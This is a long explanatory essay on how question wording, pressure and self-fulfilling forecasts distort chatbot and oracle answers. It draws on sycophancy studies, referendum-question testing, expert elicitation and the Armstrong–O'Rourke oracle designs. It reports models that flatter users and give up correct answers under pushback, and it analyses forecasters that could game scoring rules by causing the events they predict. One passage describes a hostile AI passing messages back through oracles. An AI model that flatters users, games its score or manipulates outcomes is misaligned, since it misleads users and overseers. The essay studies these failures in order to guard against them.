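
In *Sweet Talkers*, a study of relationship advice, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) rewrote 300 romantic problems as statements, conditionals, questions and commands, and gave them to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The grammatical form made no systematic difference. Wording that presupposed the user was right had a stronger influence, and the gap widened after a follow-up question. The automatic scores for whether a reply accepted the user's premises often disagreed with human scores, so the details are uncertain. But the two studies are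 consistent if removing the user's opinion is what helps, since Choi and colleagues changed the grammar but left the user's feelings in the prompt.

When the tenant rewrites "I'm convinced this old boiler is dangerous, I keep smelling gas," she should delete her conclusion but keep the smell, because it is evidence and the answer would be worse without it. The smell is also a reason to ring the gas emergency line before asking a chatbot. She can have one chat rewrite her message, then paste the result into a new chat with any memory feature switched off. This takes one extra chat, and the reply may be less sympathetic. If the answers to the original and rewritten messages differ although the facts are the same, her opinion probably affected the first answer.

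Rewording and repeating a question is more worthwhile on some subjects than others. According to figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic's classifier detected sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

### Asking in both directions

Even a question that expresses no opinion, such as "Is the boiler safe?", asks about one possibility rather than its opposite, so a model's tendency to favor "yes" or "no" can still affect the answer.

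To reduce the effect of a question's wording, *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) has a model answer the question, rewrite it with the opposite wording, write itself a short guideline for treating both versions alike, and then revise its first answer. The paper tests this on social stereotypes, where "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men" express much the same prejudice. In one benchmark, the model reads a story that doesn't reveal which person a question describes, so the right answer is "unknown". Questions with a negative slant produced about twice as much bias as the others. Averaged over eight small open models, DeFrame cut the gap between the two kinds of question by 92% and the overall bias by 93%.

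Having a model revise its answers without using the opposite wording was less reliable. When Llama 3.1 8B did this, the gap between the two wordings on gender questions grew from 3.9 points to 5.1, while the full DeFrame procedure reduced it to 2.5. Other prompts designed to reduce bias often lowered average bias without reducing the gap. DeFrame worked less well on requests for harmful text, where the same model's gap fell only from 3.1 points to 1.7. DeFrame takes four calls to the model per question.

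A user can do this by hand, but should start by asking the two versions of the question in separate chats. In a single chat, the model can make its second answer match the first, which hides any disagreement between them. After reading both answers, she can put the two questions together and ask for a joint answer.

### When "pass" and "fail" add up to more than one

Inconsistent forecasts are easy to spot, because the chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 1. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposed testing forecasting models this way, and also checking that they give the same forecast when a question is paraphrased.

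Suppose a chatbot gives a probability of 0.70 when the tenant asks "Will the boiler pass its safety inspection?" and 0.45 when she asks "Will it fail?" in a new chat. The total is 1.15. She should first check that the questions are true opposites. A boiler can fail an inspection in March and pass a second one in April, so both answers could be "yes" and the total could rightly exceed 1. Adding "at its first inspection" to both questions rules this out.

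If the forecasts still add up to 1.15, she has several ways to repair them:

| Repair | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Divide each forecast by the total | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Subtract half the excess from each | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Take the geometric mean of the odds | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Report the range | 0.55–0.70 | 0.30–0.45 |

The second repair is the same as averaging the two estimates of passing, 0.70 and 1 − 0.45. The third takes the square root of the product of the two forecasts' odds of passing, 0.70/0.30 and 0.55/0.45. This gives odds of about 1.69, or a probability of 0.63.

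The first three repairs nearly agree here, but they can differ greatly for rare events. If the forecasts are 0.02 for a leak and 0.90 for no leak, the repairs give a 2.2%, 6% and 4.5% chance of a leak. Reporting the range, 2–10%, is then more honest than reporting any one of these figures.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure the inconsistency by how much a clever bettor could be sure of winning if the forecasts were prices in a certain kind of betting market. With forecasts $p$ for an event and $q$ for its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

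$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

A pair of forecasts fails if it scores 0.01 or more. Near the middle of the scale, a pair reaches that score when the two forecasts add up to about 1.10. The inspection forecasts score 0.024 and the leak forecasts score 0.033, so both pairs fail. The leak forecasts score higher even though their total is only 0.08 away from 1, because the same gap scores higher when forecasts are near 0 or 1.

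Such gaps are common. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a forecaster that combined GPT-5.1 with news searches. The squared difference between 1 and the sum of its probabilities for opposite questions averaged 0.047, so the sum was typically off by about 0.22.

Making forecasts add up doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues found that models with more consistent forecasts were usually also better forecasters, but forcing consistency on the models of 2024 didn't improve their accuracy. Yuan and colleagues compared several repairs using the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better:

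| Repair | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency between opposites and other complete sets of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Average ten runs of the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Have an untrained model reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% |
| Have a specially trained model reconcile them | −9.3% | −86% |

The specially trained model read the reasoning behind each forecast as well as the number. Without the reasoning, its improvement in accuracy shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%.

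The tenant has no such model. The third row suggests that she shouldn't just ask a chatbot to make the two numbers agree, but she can compare the reasons behind them. Perhaps the "pass" reply relied on the boiler's yearly services and the "fail" reply on an old flue. If she includes both facts in both questions and asks again, the numbers may agree because both replies considered the same facts.

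### What averaging leaves behind

Averaging removes only the errors that differ between the answers. If $t$ is the right answer, $b$ is an error common to every wording and $w_j$ is the extra slant of wording $j$, then the average over $m$ wordings is

$$t + b + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j + \text{chance}$$

More repeats shrink the chance term. More wordings shrink the slant, provided that they lean in different directions. Neither affects $b$.

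Averaging ten independent runs should remove nine-tenths of any random part of the squared inconsistency. It removed only 42% of the total, so the random part was probably a little under half of the total. The non-random part would have remained however many runs were averaged.

In the inspection example, a lean of 0.075 towards "yes" would explain both forecasts, since 0.625 + 0.075 is 0.70 and 0.375 + 0.075 is 0.45. Asking in both directions and averaging cancels that lean. But suppose the true chance of passing is 0.525 and the chatbot overestimates old boilers' chances by 0.10 however the question is worded. The average is still 0.625. Without the lean towards "yes", its forecasts would have been 0.625 and 0.375, which add up to 1 but are each off by 0.10.

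An error shared by all the answers could come from the training text, or from a mistaken fact that the tenant copied into every version of the question. Finding it takes outside evidence, such as a service record, published failure rates or an engineer. A chatbot from another company is a weaker check, since it may have learned from much of the same text.

### Warnings and second thoughts

Warning a model about bias is easier than any of this, but it seems to do little. Everything-PR's *AI Bias Warnings* (2026), a November article on a public-relations news site, describes an experiment that Zaynab Shahid of the National University of Sciences and Technology in Islamabad published in October as *Cognitive Mirrors*. Three open models answered questions with and without an opening warning that named a bias, defined it and included an instruction to resist it. Describing a choice as a gain instead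 of a loss raised the share of "yes" answers by 53 percentage points without the warning and by 54 points with it.

Shahid also tested anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. The models' estimates were 1.9 times as large after seeing a high number as after seeing a low one. The warning lowered this to 1.6 times, a change that could easily be due to chance. The experiment had only ten scenarios for each bias, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 20B, and the largest commercial models may respond differently.

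An older study, *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2024), found that a prompt meant to make GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 aware of bias did reduce the effect of six biases. It is still unclear which biases a warning helps with, and in which models. Bhalla and Gligorić found that an instruction against sycophancy could backfire, and Dubois and colleagues found that such an instruction helped less than rewriting. A warning is easy to add, but it leaves the slanted sentence in the prompt, whereas stating both the chance of success and the chance of failure, as in the advice experiments by Zhang and colleagues, changes the sentence itself.

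Another quick check is to ask "Could you be wrong?" after the answer. *Could you be wrong* (2025) recommends this as a way to draw out counter-evidence and biases that the model can describe but left out of its reply, and illustrates it with selected examples. However, some models abandon correct answers when a user merely questions them. The tenant can use the follow-up to collect objections, but a changed verdict deserves no extra trust unless a new fact or argument supports it.

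### When to discard the answer

Differing answers across wordings matter when they affect what the asker will do. Suppose the tenant would pay for a repair before the inspection if the chance of passing were below 0.60. One of her estimates, 0.55, is below that threshold and the other, 0.70, is above it, so she shouldn't base the decision on either one. If her threshold were 0.30, both estimates would be high enough for her to wait, and she could ignore the disagreement.

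A yes-or-no question needs a few repeats before a difference between wordings means anything. If a user tries two wordings in three new chats each, and gets "safe" every time with one and "dangerous" every time with the other, the wording is the likely cause, because chance alone would produce a complete split at most about 3% of the time. If the answers split two to one in opposite directions, the user has learned very little, because chance would produce that result more than a quarter of the time if the model were equally likely to give either answer.

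She should also discard a verdict if the chatbot repeatedly says "yes" to both of two questions that are exact opposites, or "no" to both. Averaging those replies would give a figure near 50%, which looks like a considered estimate of uncertainty but may only reflect the chatbot's bias toward one word. If answers to the same wording vary enough to change her decision, they are too unstable to use, even though the wording isn't the cause.

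Before giving up, she can add whatever fact the replies disagreed about and ask both versions once more. Rewording until the answers agree would be a mistake, because with enough attempts two of them will match by chance. If the answers still differ, she can use the reasons in the replies as a list of things to check, such as the flue's condition or the date of the last service, and get the final answer from someone who can inspect the boiler.

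## Guarding against questioners who steer on purpose

Rewording a question to check an answer also shows the questioner which wording produces the answer they would like. The check is useful to a tenant who wants to know whether her boiler is safe. But if her landlord wants to tell a housing tribunal that an AI system judged it safe, he can run the same check and quote only the version that suits him. He has no reason to tell the tribunal how he got that answer.

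He can try wordings until one works, argue with the chatbot until it changes its answer, or ask only the questions whose answers will help him. Each method produces a genuine quotation, so the tribunal won't catch him by confirming that the text came from the chatbot.

### Trying wordings until one works

Suppose each wording has a 30% chance of producing the answer "safe". If he tries five and the results are independent, his chance of getting at least one "safe" is

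$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

A program can write and send far more variants of a question than a person can. Even if only one attempt in fifty works, a hundred attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success.

Real wordings are related, which lowers these figures. If "Is the boiler safe?" fails, "Is this boiler safe to use?" probably will too, because the two usually get the same answer. Suppose each of the four later wordings has an even chance of repeating the first result. After a first failure, each fails with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.85. The chance of at least one success in five is then $1 - 0.7 \times 0.85^4$, or about 63%. If the later wordings always repeated the first result, the chance would be only 30%, the same as for a single try.

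A landlord who understands this will try very different wordings. In Parikh's tests, GPT-5.6 Luna agreed less often when the user added "right?" but much more often after "I've settled on it", so the failure of one kind of hint is little evidence that another kind will fail.

The damage to the tribunal is easiest to see in what it should believe afterwards. Suppose the chatbot answers "safe" 80% of the time when a boiler is safe and 30% of the time when it is dangerous, and the tribunal starts out thinking the two equally likely. If the attempts are independent, Bayes' rule gives these results:

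| What the tribunal knows | Probability that the boiler is safe |
|---|---|
| He asked once and got "safe" | 73% |
| He got at least one "safe" in five tries | 55% |
| He got exactly one "safe" in five tries | 2% |
| He got exactly four in five | 94% |

"At least one in five" is nearly worthless as evidence, because he would probably have found a "safe" either way. But a tribunal that sees one answer and assumes he asked once will believe 73%. He gains from that mistake, and reporting every wording with its answer removes the gain because the failures now count against him. It also helps an honest landlord who got four out of five. (With related wordings, the 2% and the 94% would both be less extreme.)

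A rule like this is hard to enforce if he keeps the records himself. The company that runs the chatbot could supply a log of his account, but it wouldn't show what he tried on a friend's.

### Pressing until the model gives way

In November 2026 UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and University College London published a report called *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claimed expertise, and finally with fabricated evidence. Every model abandoned correct answers under this pressure, and some even gave answers denying that carbon dioxide is the main cause of climate change.

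Heath (2026) reports in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information, report finds* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users disagreed. The best models had answered 88–96% of textbook-style climate questions correctly. If their accuracy was similar here before users disagreed, they lost roughly a third or more of their correct answers under pressure.

Global Issues reports that, of the answers that changed, roughly eight in ten changed at the first disagreement. So if 33 correct answers in every hundred changed, about 26 did so before the user had claimed any expertise or invented any evidence. Leona Verdadero, the report's lead author at UNESCO, put it more broadly in an interview, saying that a model can reverse its answer in eight out of ten cases when a user pushes back. If that meant 80% of all correct answers, it would not fit a fall of 31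 to 35 points.

The later challenges tested only the answers that had survived the earlier ones, so this doesn't show that invented evidence is weaker than a bare objection. Part of the fall may also be ordinary instability, since *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* found that some models change their answers with no pushback. Every model gave way, but not necessarily often. GPT-6 Astra hardly ever changed its moral verdicts after a single line of pushback, though a series of escalating challenges is a harder test.

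One objection from the landlord may be enough to change the answer, and he can crop it out of the screenshot. The tribunal can ask for the whole conversation, or accept only the first reply in a new one. If he has new evidence, such as a service record, he can start again and include it in the opening question. This keeps his arguing from influencing the answer, but he could still make up the service record. In the medical experiments by Ping and colleagues, models were more likely to accept a false claim when the opening question cited invented research, so somebody has to check the facts.

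### Questions that nobody asks

A complete log of wordings and objections still leaves out the questions the landlord avoided, such as what the boiler's new rumbling noise could mean. The tenant is best placed to notice the gap because she has heard the noise, so a tribunal could let her add questions and read both sets of answers together.

A questioner can also look for subjects on which the oracle is weak. In the climate report, even the strongest systems were right only 71–77% of the time about whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim. When asked whether two climate policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as their separate effects, the models averaged 33.8%, about the same as guessing among the three options. Accuracy also varied by language, averaging 88.6% in English and 78.3% in Swahili. Someone who wants a wrong answer to quote is more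 likely to get one in these areas, although he can't be sure that the error will be the one he wants.

### Publishing the questions and voting on them

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom expected in 2012 that control over an oracle's questions would be valuable and that people would have reason to abuse it. They proposed publishing questions in advance and requiring a nine-tenths vote to approve them. They did not test either rule, but we can work out roughly what each would do.

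If the landlord has to publish his wording in advance, he can no longer try five and pick one that gets "safe", so his chance of getting that answer drops from 83% back to 30%. But this works only if he can't test wordings beforehand. With a public chatbot, he can try fifty at home and publish the one that worked. The rule suits an oracle that nobody can consult in private, which is closer to the isolated system the 2012 paper describes than to anything people use now. Publication is still useful with a chatbot because it gives the tenant time to write a rival version, and the tribunal can put both to the model.

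The nine-tenths vote stops a simple majority from approving a slanted question. On a committee of ten, nine members have to agree, so eight friends of the landlord could not approve his wording by themselves. But any two members can block a question. If each member independently approves a fair question 90% of the time, it passes only 74% of the time, and deliberate blocking would lower that further.

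Two members can block a question if they fear the answer. The vote therefore protects well against slanted wording but does little to stop members from controlling which questions get asked. That may be the more serious danger, because a blocked question produces no answer for anyone to examine.

Approval also doesn't make a request harmless. A committee could approve the question "How can the landlord avoid replacing this boiler?" as written and get a plan that serves the landlord.

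### Two referendum questions

Outsiders have checked questions written by people with a stake in the answer. When a bill for a British referendum contains the question, the *Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000* requires the independent Electoral Commission to publish its views on whether the question is intelligible. The Commission takes intelligibility to include neutrality. It cannot veto the question under that provision, and lawmakers decide what goes on the ballot paper.

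In 2012 the Scottish Government, which wanted independence, proposed to ask "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" The Commission had the polling company Ipsos test this in interviews with 203 people and ten focus groups with another 62. People found the question clear and could answer it as they intended, but supporters and opponents of independence alike thought "Do you agree" leaned towards "yes", as Ipsos' *Referendum on Scottish Independence* reports. Ipsos recommended "Should Scotland be an independent country?" In early 2013 the Commission advised the same change, and the Scottish Government and both campaigns accepted it immediately, according to McEwen, in *A Question of Fairness?*

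The people Ipsos interviewed didn't expect the original wording to affect the result much. That is weak evidence, because people often fail to notice what has influenced them. Polling gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Lord Ashcroft Polls' *Electoral Commission rejects SNP’s biased referendum question* (2013) gives support for independence under three wordings:

| Question | Support for independence |
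|---|---|
| The original wording | 41% |
| The same, with "agree or disagree" | 39% |
| Become independent, or remain part of the United Kingdom? | 33% |

With 1,000 people per wording, chance could easily explain the two-point difference but not the eight-point one. The lowest figure comes from a question that also reminds people of what they would be leaving, so it may not measure the effect of "agree" alone. Lord Ashcroft publicly criticized the original wording, and Scotland eventually used a question that was not among these three.

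The European Union question took longer to settle. During work on an earlier bill in 2013, the Electoral Commission wanted wording that made clear the United Kingdom was already a member. It offered Parliament two versions but had no time to test one of them fully. The government's 2015 bill used the other: "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with the answers "yes" and "no". After five focus groups and 89 interviews, most of them short, the Electoral Commission (2015) recommended adding "or leave the European Union" to the question and changing the answers to "Remain a member of the European Union" and "Leave the European Union".

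The Commission was concerned that campaigners and some of the public saw the yes-or-no version as biased, because it named only one option and made "yes" the answer for the status quo. The Commission itself did not think the question was "significantly leading", but people who think a question is rigged may not accept the result. That is a good reason to change a referendum question. It is a much weaker reason to change a question to an oracle, where what matters is whether the wording changes the answer.

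In *The EU Referendum Bill raises important questions*, Renwick and Hazell supported the government's decision to accept the advice but doubted that the new wording was neutral. The wording didn't seem to push voters in the polling booth, but "leave" fits easily into a campaign slogan and "remain" does not, and two groups called Leave.eu and Vote Leave had already appeared. They noted that of 264 referendums in independent democracies since 1990, all but six used a yes-or-no question. They also saw a hint in the Commission's report that the complaints of bias may have been prompted by "remain" itself, the word that made it clear the UK was already a member, so fixing the ambiguity may have introduced a slant.

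Nobody disputes that "Do you agree" was worse than "Should", but in less clear cases neutrality depends partly on who is judging. The Sunday Post's *The big question* reports that experts thought even the approved Scottish wording helped the independence side by giving it the positive answer. McEwen objected instead that the question couldn't be unambiguous, because nobody could say in advance what independence would involve. An oracle asked such a question would have to fill in the missing details itself.

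### Experts who answer other people's questions

Scientists sometimes need a number that nobody has measured, such as how fast a new animal disease will spread, and they ask experts to estimate it. Structured expert elicitation is a set of procedures for doing this without letting the most senior person, or the person who ordered the study, decide the result. EFSA's *Guidance on expert knowledge elicitation in food and feed safety risk assessment* (2014), from the European Food Safety Authority, covers three methods:

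- In the Sheffield method, experts make private judgments and then work with a facilitator towards a shared one. SHELF is a widely used package for running it.
- In the Delphi method, experts answer in several anonymous rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between.
- In Cooke's method, experts also answer test questions whose answers the organisers already know, and those who do well get more weight.

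The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) combines several of these features. As Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018) explains, experts start by clarifying what the questions mean, then privately give a best estimate and a range. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, written for people who run trials on rare diseases, recommends plotting everyone's estimates without names, so that nobody defers to a famous colleague. The experts discuss the plots and then answer again.

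*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* calls for a predefined question about something that people could in principle observe, with the place, period and units stated. "Is the boiler safe?" would not meet this standard. "What is the probability that this boiler will fail a gas safety inspection in this flat before 31 March?" comes much closer, and leaves a landlord much less room to claim afterwards that "safe" meant something else.

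Ideally, the people who write the questions have no stake in the answers. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model* describes one team that prepares the elicitation and a separate group of experts who answer, but the preparing team often includes decision-makers and other stakeholders. People may also play several roles if the organisers specify the roles clearly and keep the resulting biases small. The method protects against a single interested person writing the question alone, but it doesn't guarantee that nobody involved has an interest.

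A tribunal questioning a chatbot could likewise have someone other than the landlord or tenant write the question, and use Cooke's test questions to check the wording as well as the chatbot. Suppose engineers have already inspected twenty boilers. The tribunal could ask about each one in the landlord's wording and again in the tenant's. If the landlord's wording leads the chatbot to call known-dangerous boilers safe, the tribunal can measure how much to distrust answers to that wording.

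Pooling answers from ten sessions with one chatbot helps less than pooling answers from experts who trained in different places, because the experts make partly different mistakes, while the sessions share most of theirs.

### What the people who approve questions can do

All of this takes time. The Scottish interviews and focus groups alone took four weeks for one ten-word question. By September 2015, more than fourteen years after the law took effect, the Commission was on its eleventh assessment. Expert elicitation is also slow and expensive, and *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* suggests that financial and practical constraints may be why conservation scientists still mostly consult experts informally. A program can run a split-ballot experiment on a chatbot in minutes, but getting people to agree on the wordings takes longer. Formal approval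 makes sense for a court case or a national policy, but hardly for the questions people type every day.

The more serious objection is that whoever approves the questions gains the power to steer. The Electoral Commission has no formal power to choose the subject of a referendum or stop one from taking place. But the politicians took its advice in both cases, so in practice its view of neutral wording came close to deciding how the questions were worded.

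That gives campaigners a reason to lobby the Commission. In 2015 it received many public submissions that it thought were prompted by UKIP, a party that wanted to leave the EU. Some used the same or similar text, and many arrived in the day or two after the party's own submission. The Labour Party, which wanted to stay, made no official submission. The Commission warned that such responses did not necessarily represent the public, but said it had seriously considered the public's views on yes-or-no questions. Renwick and Hazell thought it might be hard for an impartial body to reject a complaint when the other side offers no counter-argument. They suggested that it investigate such complaints itself, for example by consulting experts on campaigning or marketing.

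A tribunal could avoid much of this by not requiring approval for questions. The landlord and the tenant would each submit the same number of questions, the chatbot would answer all of them in new conversations, and the tribunal would read every answer. Neither side could block the other's questions, and the tribunal would see a slanted wording alongside its opposite. This is quick, and it fits the finding that opposing framings weaken each other's effect on people.

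Having each side ask its own questions fails when one side doesn't turn up, as Labour didn't, or doesn't know enough to ask about the noise. Somebody else then has to write the missing questions, which gives that person some power to steer. If the tribunal publishes the questions along with the answers, anyone who suspects a slant can at least reword the questions and ask again.

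## Asking for forecasts that change what they forecast

Publishing a question with its answer helps other people spot slanted wording, but it can also change the outcome being forecast. Suppose a newspaper asks an oracle for the risk of a bank run (a rush by customers to withdraw their money) and prints the answer. If the printed risk is below 30%, customers stay calm and the true risk is 5%. If it is 30% or more, enough customers panic to raise the true risk to 90%.

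| Printed risk | True risk once people have read it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 40% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% |

Forecasts of 20% and 40% are wrong, but 5% and 90% are both exactly right. So even an oracle that knows everything about the bank and its customers has two accurate answers to a neutrally worded question. The choice between them must depend on something other than accuracy, such as a preference inside the oracle, an accident of its training, or written criteria like those in the Scientist AI design.

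### Fixed points

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a mathematical framework for "performative" forecasts, which change what they forecast. In one of its examples, a lender estimates that a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts also change which roads people take, and crime forecasts change where police patrol, which may deter crime.

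If $f(p)$ is the true probability once people have read a forecast of $p$, an accurate forecast satisfies

$$f(p) = p$$

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. The bank run has two, but some questions have none. If forecasting a traffic jam always clears the road and forecasting a clear road always causes a jam, every forecast will be wrong. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) notes that at least one fixed point exists if people's response is continuous, meaning that a slightly different forecast changes the outcome only slightly.

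In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that a forecaster can always predict social events accurately, in a suitably defined sense, no matter how the forecasts influence people. But Perdomo also showed that these accurate forecasts are often undesirable. For example, printing a 90% chance that a bank will fail can ruin the bank and so make the forecast correct.

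### How a score can favour the bank run

Developers commonly score forecasts with a proper scoring rule, under which an honest forecast gets the best expected score as long as it can't affect the outcome. The squared penalty described earlier is one such rule. It gives an accurate forecast $p$ an expected penalty of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0475 for the printed 5% and 0.09 for the printed 90%. A system that accounted for its own influence and minimised this penalty would print 5%.

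That is only luck. If the risk were 15% even when customers stayed calm, the accurate calm forecast would have an expected penalty of 0.1275, and the system would do better by forecasting 90% and causing the run. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) explains that all proper scoring rules give better expected scores when the true probabilities are more extreme, so a forecaster that can influence the outcome can gain by making it more predictable.

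The forecast with the best expected score can be inaccurate. In a coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues, the forecast changes the odds. If the chance of heads is 60% plus a fifth of the forecast, 75% is the only accurate forecast. A forecast of 83% makes the true chance about 77%, but its expected penalty is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

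Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem in some situations, and errors above 5–10% were common in their simulations. For questions with two possible outcomes, they can design a rule that keeps the error as small as they like. But the reward for accuracy then varies hugely, perhaps from millions of dollars near one probability to a few cents near another. If there are several fixed points, the rule still favours either the highest or the lowest. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

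These results apply to a system that picks its forecasts for their effect on its score, and ordinary training may not produce such a system. Developers usually collect past data, fit a model to it, use the model, and later retrain it. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the results of its use leaves it unchanged. In the bank example, a newspaper that starts by printing a 20% chance of a run will see runs 5% of the time, retrain, and settle at 5%. One that starts at 40% will settle at 90% because of its starting forecast, even though it has no goal of causing a run.

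Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked in a 2019 forum discussion why anyone should mind if normal training converges to a fixed point. Hudson lists ways the more worrying kind of forecaster could still arise. For example, a model might search possible answers for the one with the best expected score, or companies might keep the models whose forecasts come true. We can't tell from either argument how often current models do this.

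Retraining doesn't always settle on one model, either. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that a single stable model may not exist, or may be impractical to compute. For systems that keep learning from their errors, it offers a weaker guarantee that needs no assumptions about how people respond.

### Topic, audience and timing

The questioner largely decides whether an answer can affect the event it predicts. Predicting an eclipse can't cause one, but if a newspaper asks the oracle whether a bank will fail and prints the answer, a prediction of failure can cause a run that makes the bank fail.

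Who reads the forecast matters as much as its topic. If only a regulator reads it and keeps it secret, the regulator might still act on it, but customers can't react to it in the way that gave the question two accurate answers.

The timing of a question can leave no forecast that is both accurate and harmless. Suppose rumours have made customers so nervous that any printed risk of 4% or more causes a panic, which raises the true risk from 5% to 90%. The only accurate forecast is then 90%. Someone who has bet against the bank's shares doesn't need a leading question to cause a panic, because he can wait for the rumours, ask a neutral question, and insist on publishing an accurate answer. A printed forecast of 3% would be two points too low, but it would keep customers calm and have a lower expected squared penalty than the accurate 90%.

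### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed removing the reward for influence. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. The questioner asks about something that a program can check later, such as whether there will be a run on the bank by Friday.
2. The oracle produces an answer. Before anyone reads it, a random device decides whether to hide it, perhaps one time in a hundred.
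3. If the device hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. A program waits until Friday, compares the answer with what happened, and gives the oracle its score.
4. Otherwise the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward is therefore

$$R = I \times S$$

where $S$ is the score from a proper scoring rule and $I$ is 1 if the device hid the answer and 0 if it didn't. Manipulating a reader can't raise the reward, because every answer with a reader earns zero. The oracle does best by giving the probability of a run in the case where nobody sees its forecast.

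If that probability is 7%, the oracle answers 7%. It no longer has two accurate answers to choose between, but the newspaper's readers get a forecast that assumes they haven't read it. Once they have read it, the true risk is 5%. That small error is harmless, but if customers were already nervous and the risk without anyone reading the forecast were 35%, the oracle would answer 35% and the newspaper would cause a run by printing it. The design removes the oracle's reason to steer people but does not stop its answers from affecting them.

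In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a simple neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies, and compared hidden forecasts with published ones. Published forecasts were partly self-fulfilling, because the actual profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If the network published a forecast of 6 for a company due to make 6, the company would make 7.8. Only a published forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

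The questioner has to make sure that hidden answers can be tested. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, doctors must give the treatment when the device hides the answer, or there is nothing to score. The oracle learns only from hidden answers, so if the device hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle needs about 10,000 questions to get 100 scores. A disaster that destroys the scoring program leaves no score, as the researcher Wei Dai pointed out, so the oracle may give false reassurance about the worst events.

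*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a version that doesn't need to hide any real answers. The system forecasts what would happen in an imagined world where people see a blank screen. But it never observes anyone looking at a blank screen, so Holtman suggests learning from times when people received answers to unrelated questions, which gave them as little relevant information as a blank screen would.

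### Other readers and other oracles

Both versions assume that hiding an answer removes the influence of forecasts on the event. That assumption fails if the newspaper asks a rival company's oracle when the answer is hidden. The rival oracle might answer 5% or 90%, and the counterfactual oracle then has to forecast what will happen given that answer. The rival oracle's answer therefore determines which forecast is accurate. For this reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking another oracle the same question after hiding an answer. A newspaper can promise not to do this, but it can't stop the bank's customers from asking their own chatbots.

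A forecast can also carry a message from a hostile AI system that appears during the period the forecast covers. Suppose the questioner promises that, if the oracle's answer stays hidden, she will write a message in a week that is as useful as possible to her past self. She asks the oracle to predict that message. If a hostile system takes over during the week, it can write the message instead. An accurate oracle will then deliver the hostile system's words to people in the present, even though the oracle has no hostile aim.

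The commenter cousin_it raised this objection and added that a chain of oracles with overlapping forecast periods could pass such a message back from decades ahead. As a precaution, the commenter suggested using only short-range oracles and never using one within the forecast period of another, which would require worldwide coordination. Wei Dai replied that the attack also requires the hostile system to accept some loss in its own world to gain control of another, and that using the oracle might still be the best option in some circumstances.

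### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, must pick its answer from a short list that the questioner believes contains nothing dangerous. The simplest list is "yes" and "no", which makes it hard for the oracle to persuade anyone to do much.

The list of allowed answers reflects the questioner's goals. A landlord who asks which step would do most for the heating might offer "service the boiler", "replace the thermostat" and "do nothing". The oracle can pick the best of the three, but it can't recommend a new boiler. Armstrong and O'Rourke write that the list "partially defines the question", and the reward defines the rest. Rewarding low cost would produce different advice from the same list than rewarding warm rooms.

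An oracle's forecast can still be self-fulfilling because people read it. If an oracle names the share that will rise most this week, investors may buy it and make the forecast come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it. The worst questions are those where an unlikely outcome becomes likely just because the oracle predicts it.

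A questioner also can't safely get a longer answer by splitting it between oracles. Two oracles that each pick from 32 safe messages can together produce 1,024 combinations, some of which may be dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow this only if the questioner can check and score each part before asking for the next. Each oracle must also optimize only for its current answer, or it could build a dangerous message over several questions.

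### What people proposed to ask

In *Contest* (July 2019), Armstrong offered $1,000 for questions that would get useful work out of either oracle design. One of his examples was choosing which AI safety team to fund. With the low-bandwidth oracle, the funder asks which team on a list to support, then picks another at random for comparison. After a year, the oracle earns its reward if the team it chose did better. With the counterfactual oracle, the funder promises to support two random teams if the answer stays hidden, and asks which team would most consistently beat the others. In both cases, the funder's later judgment determines which team counts as better.

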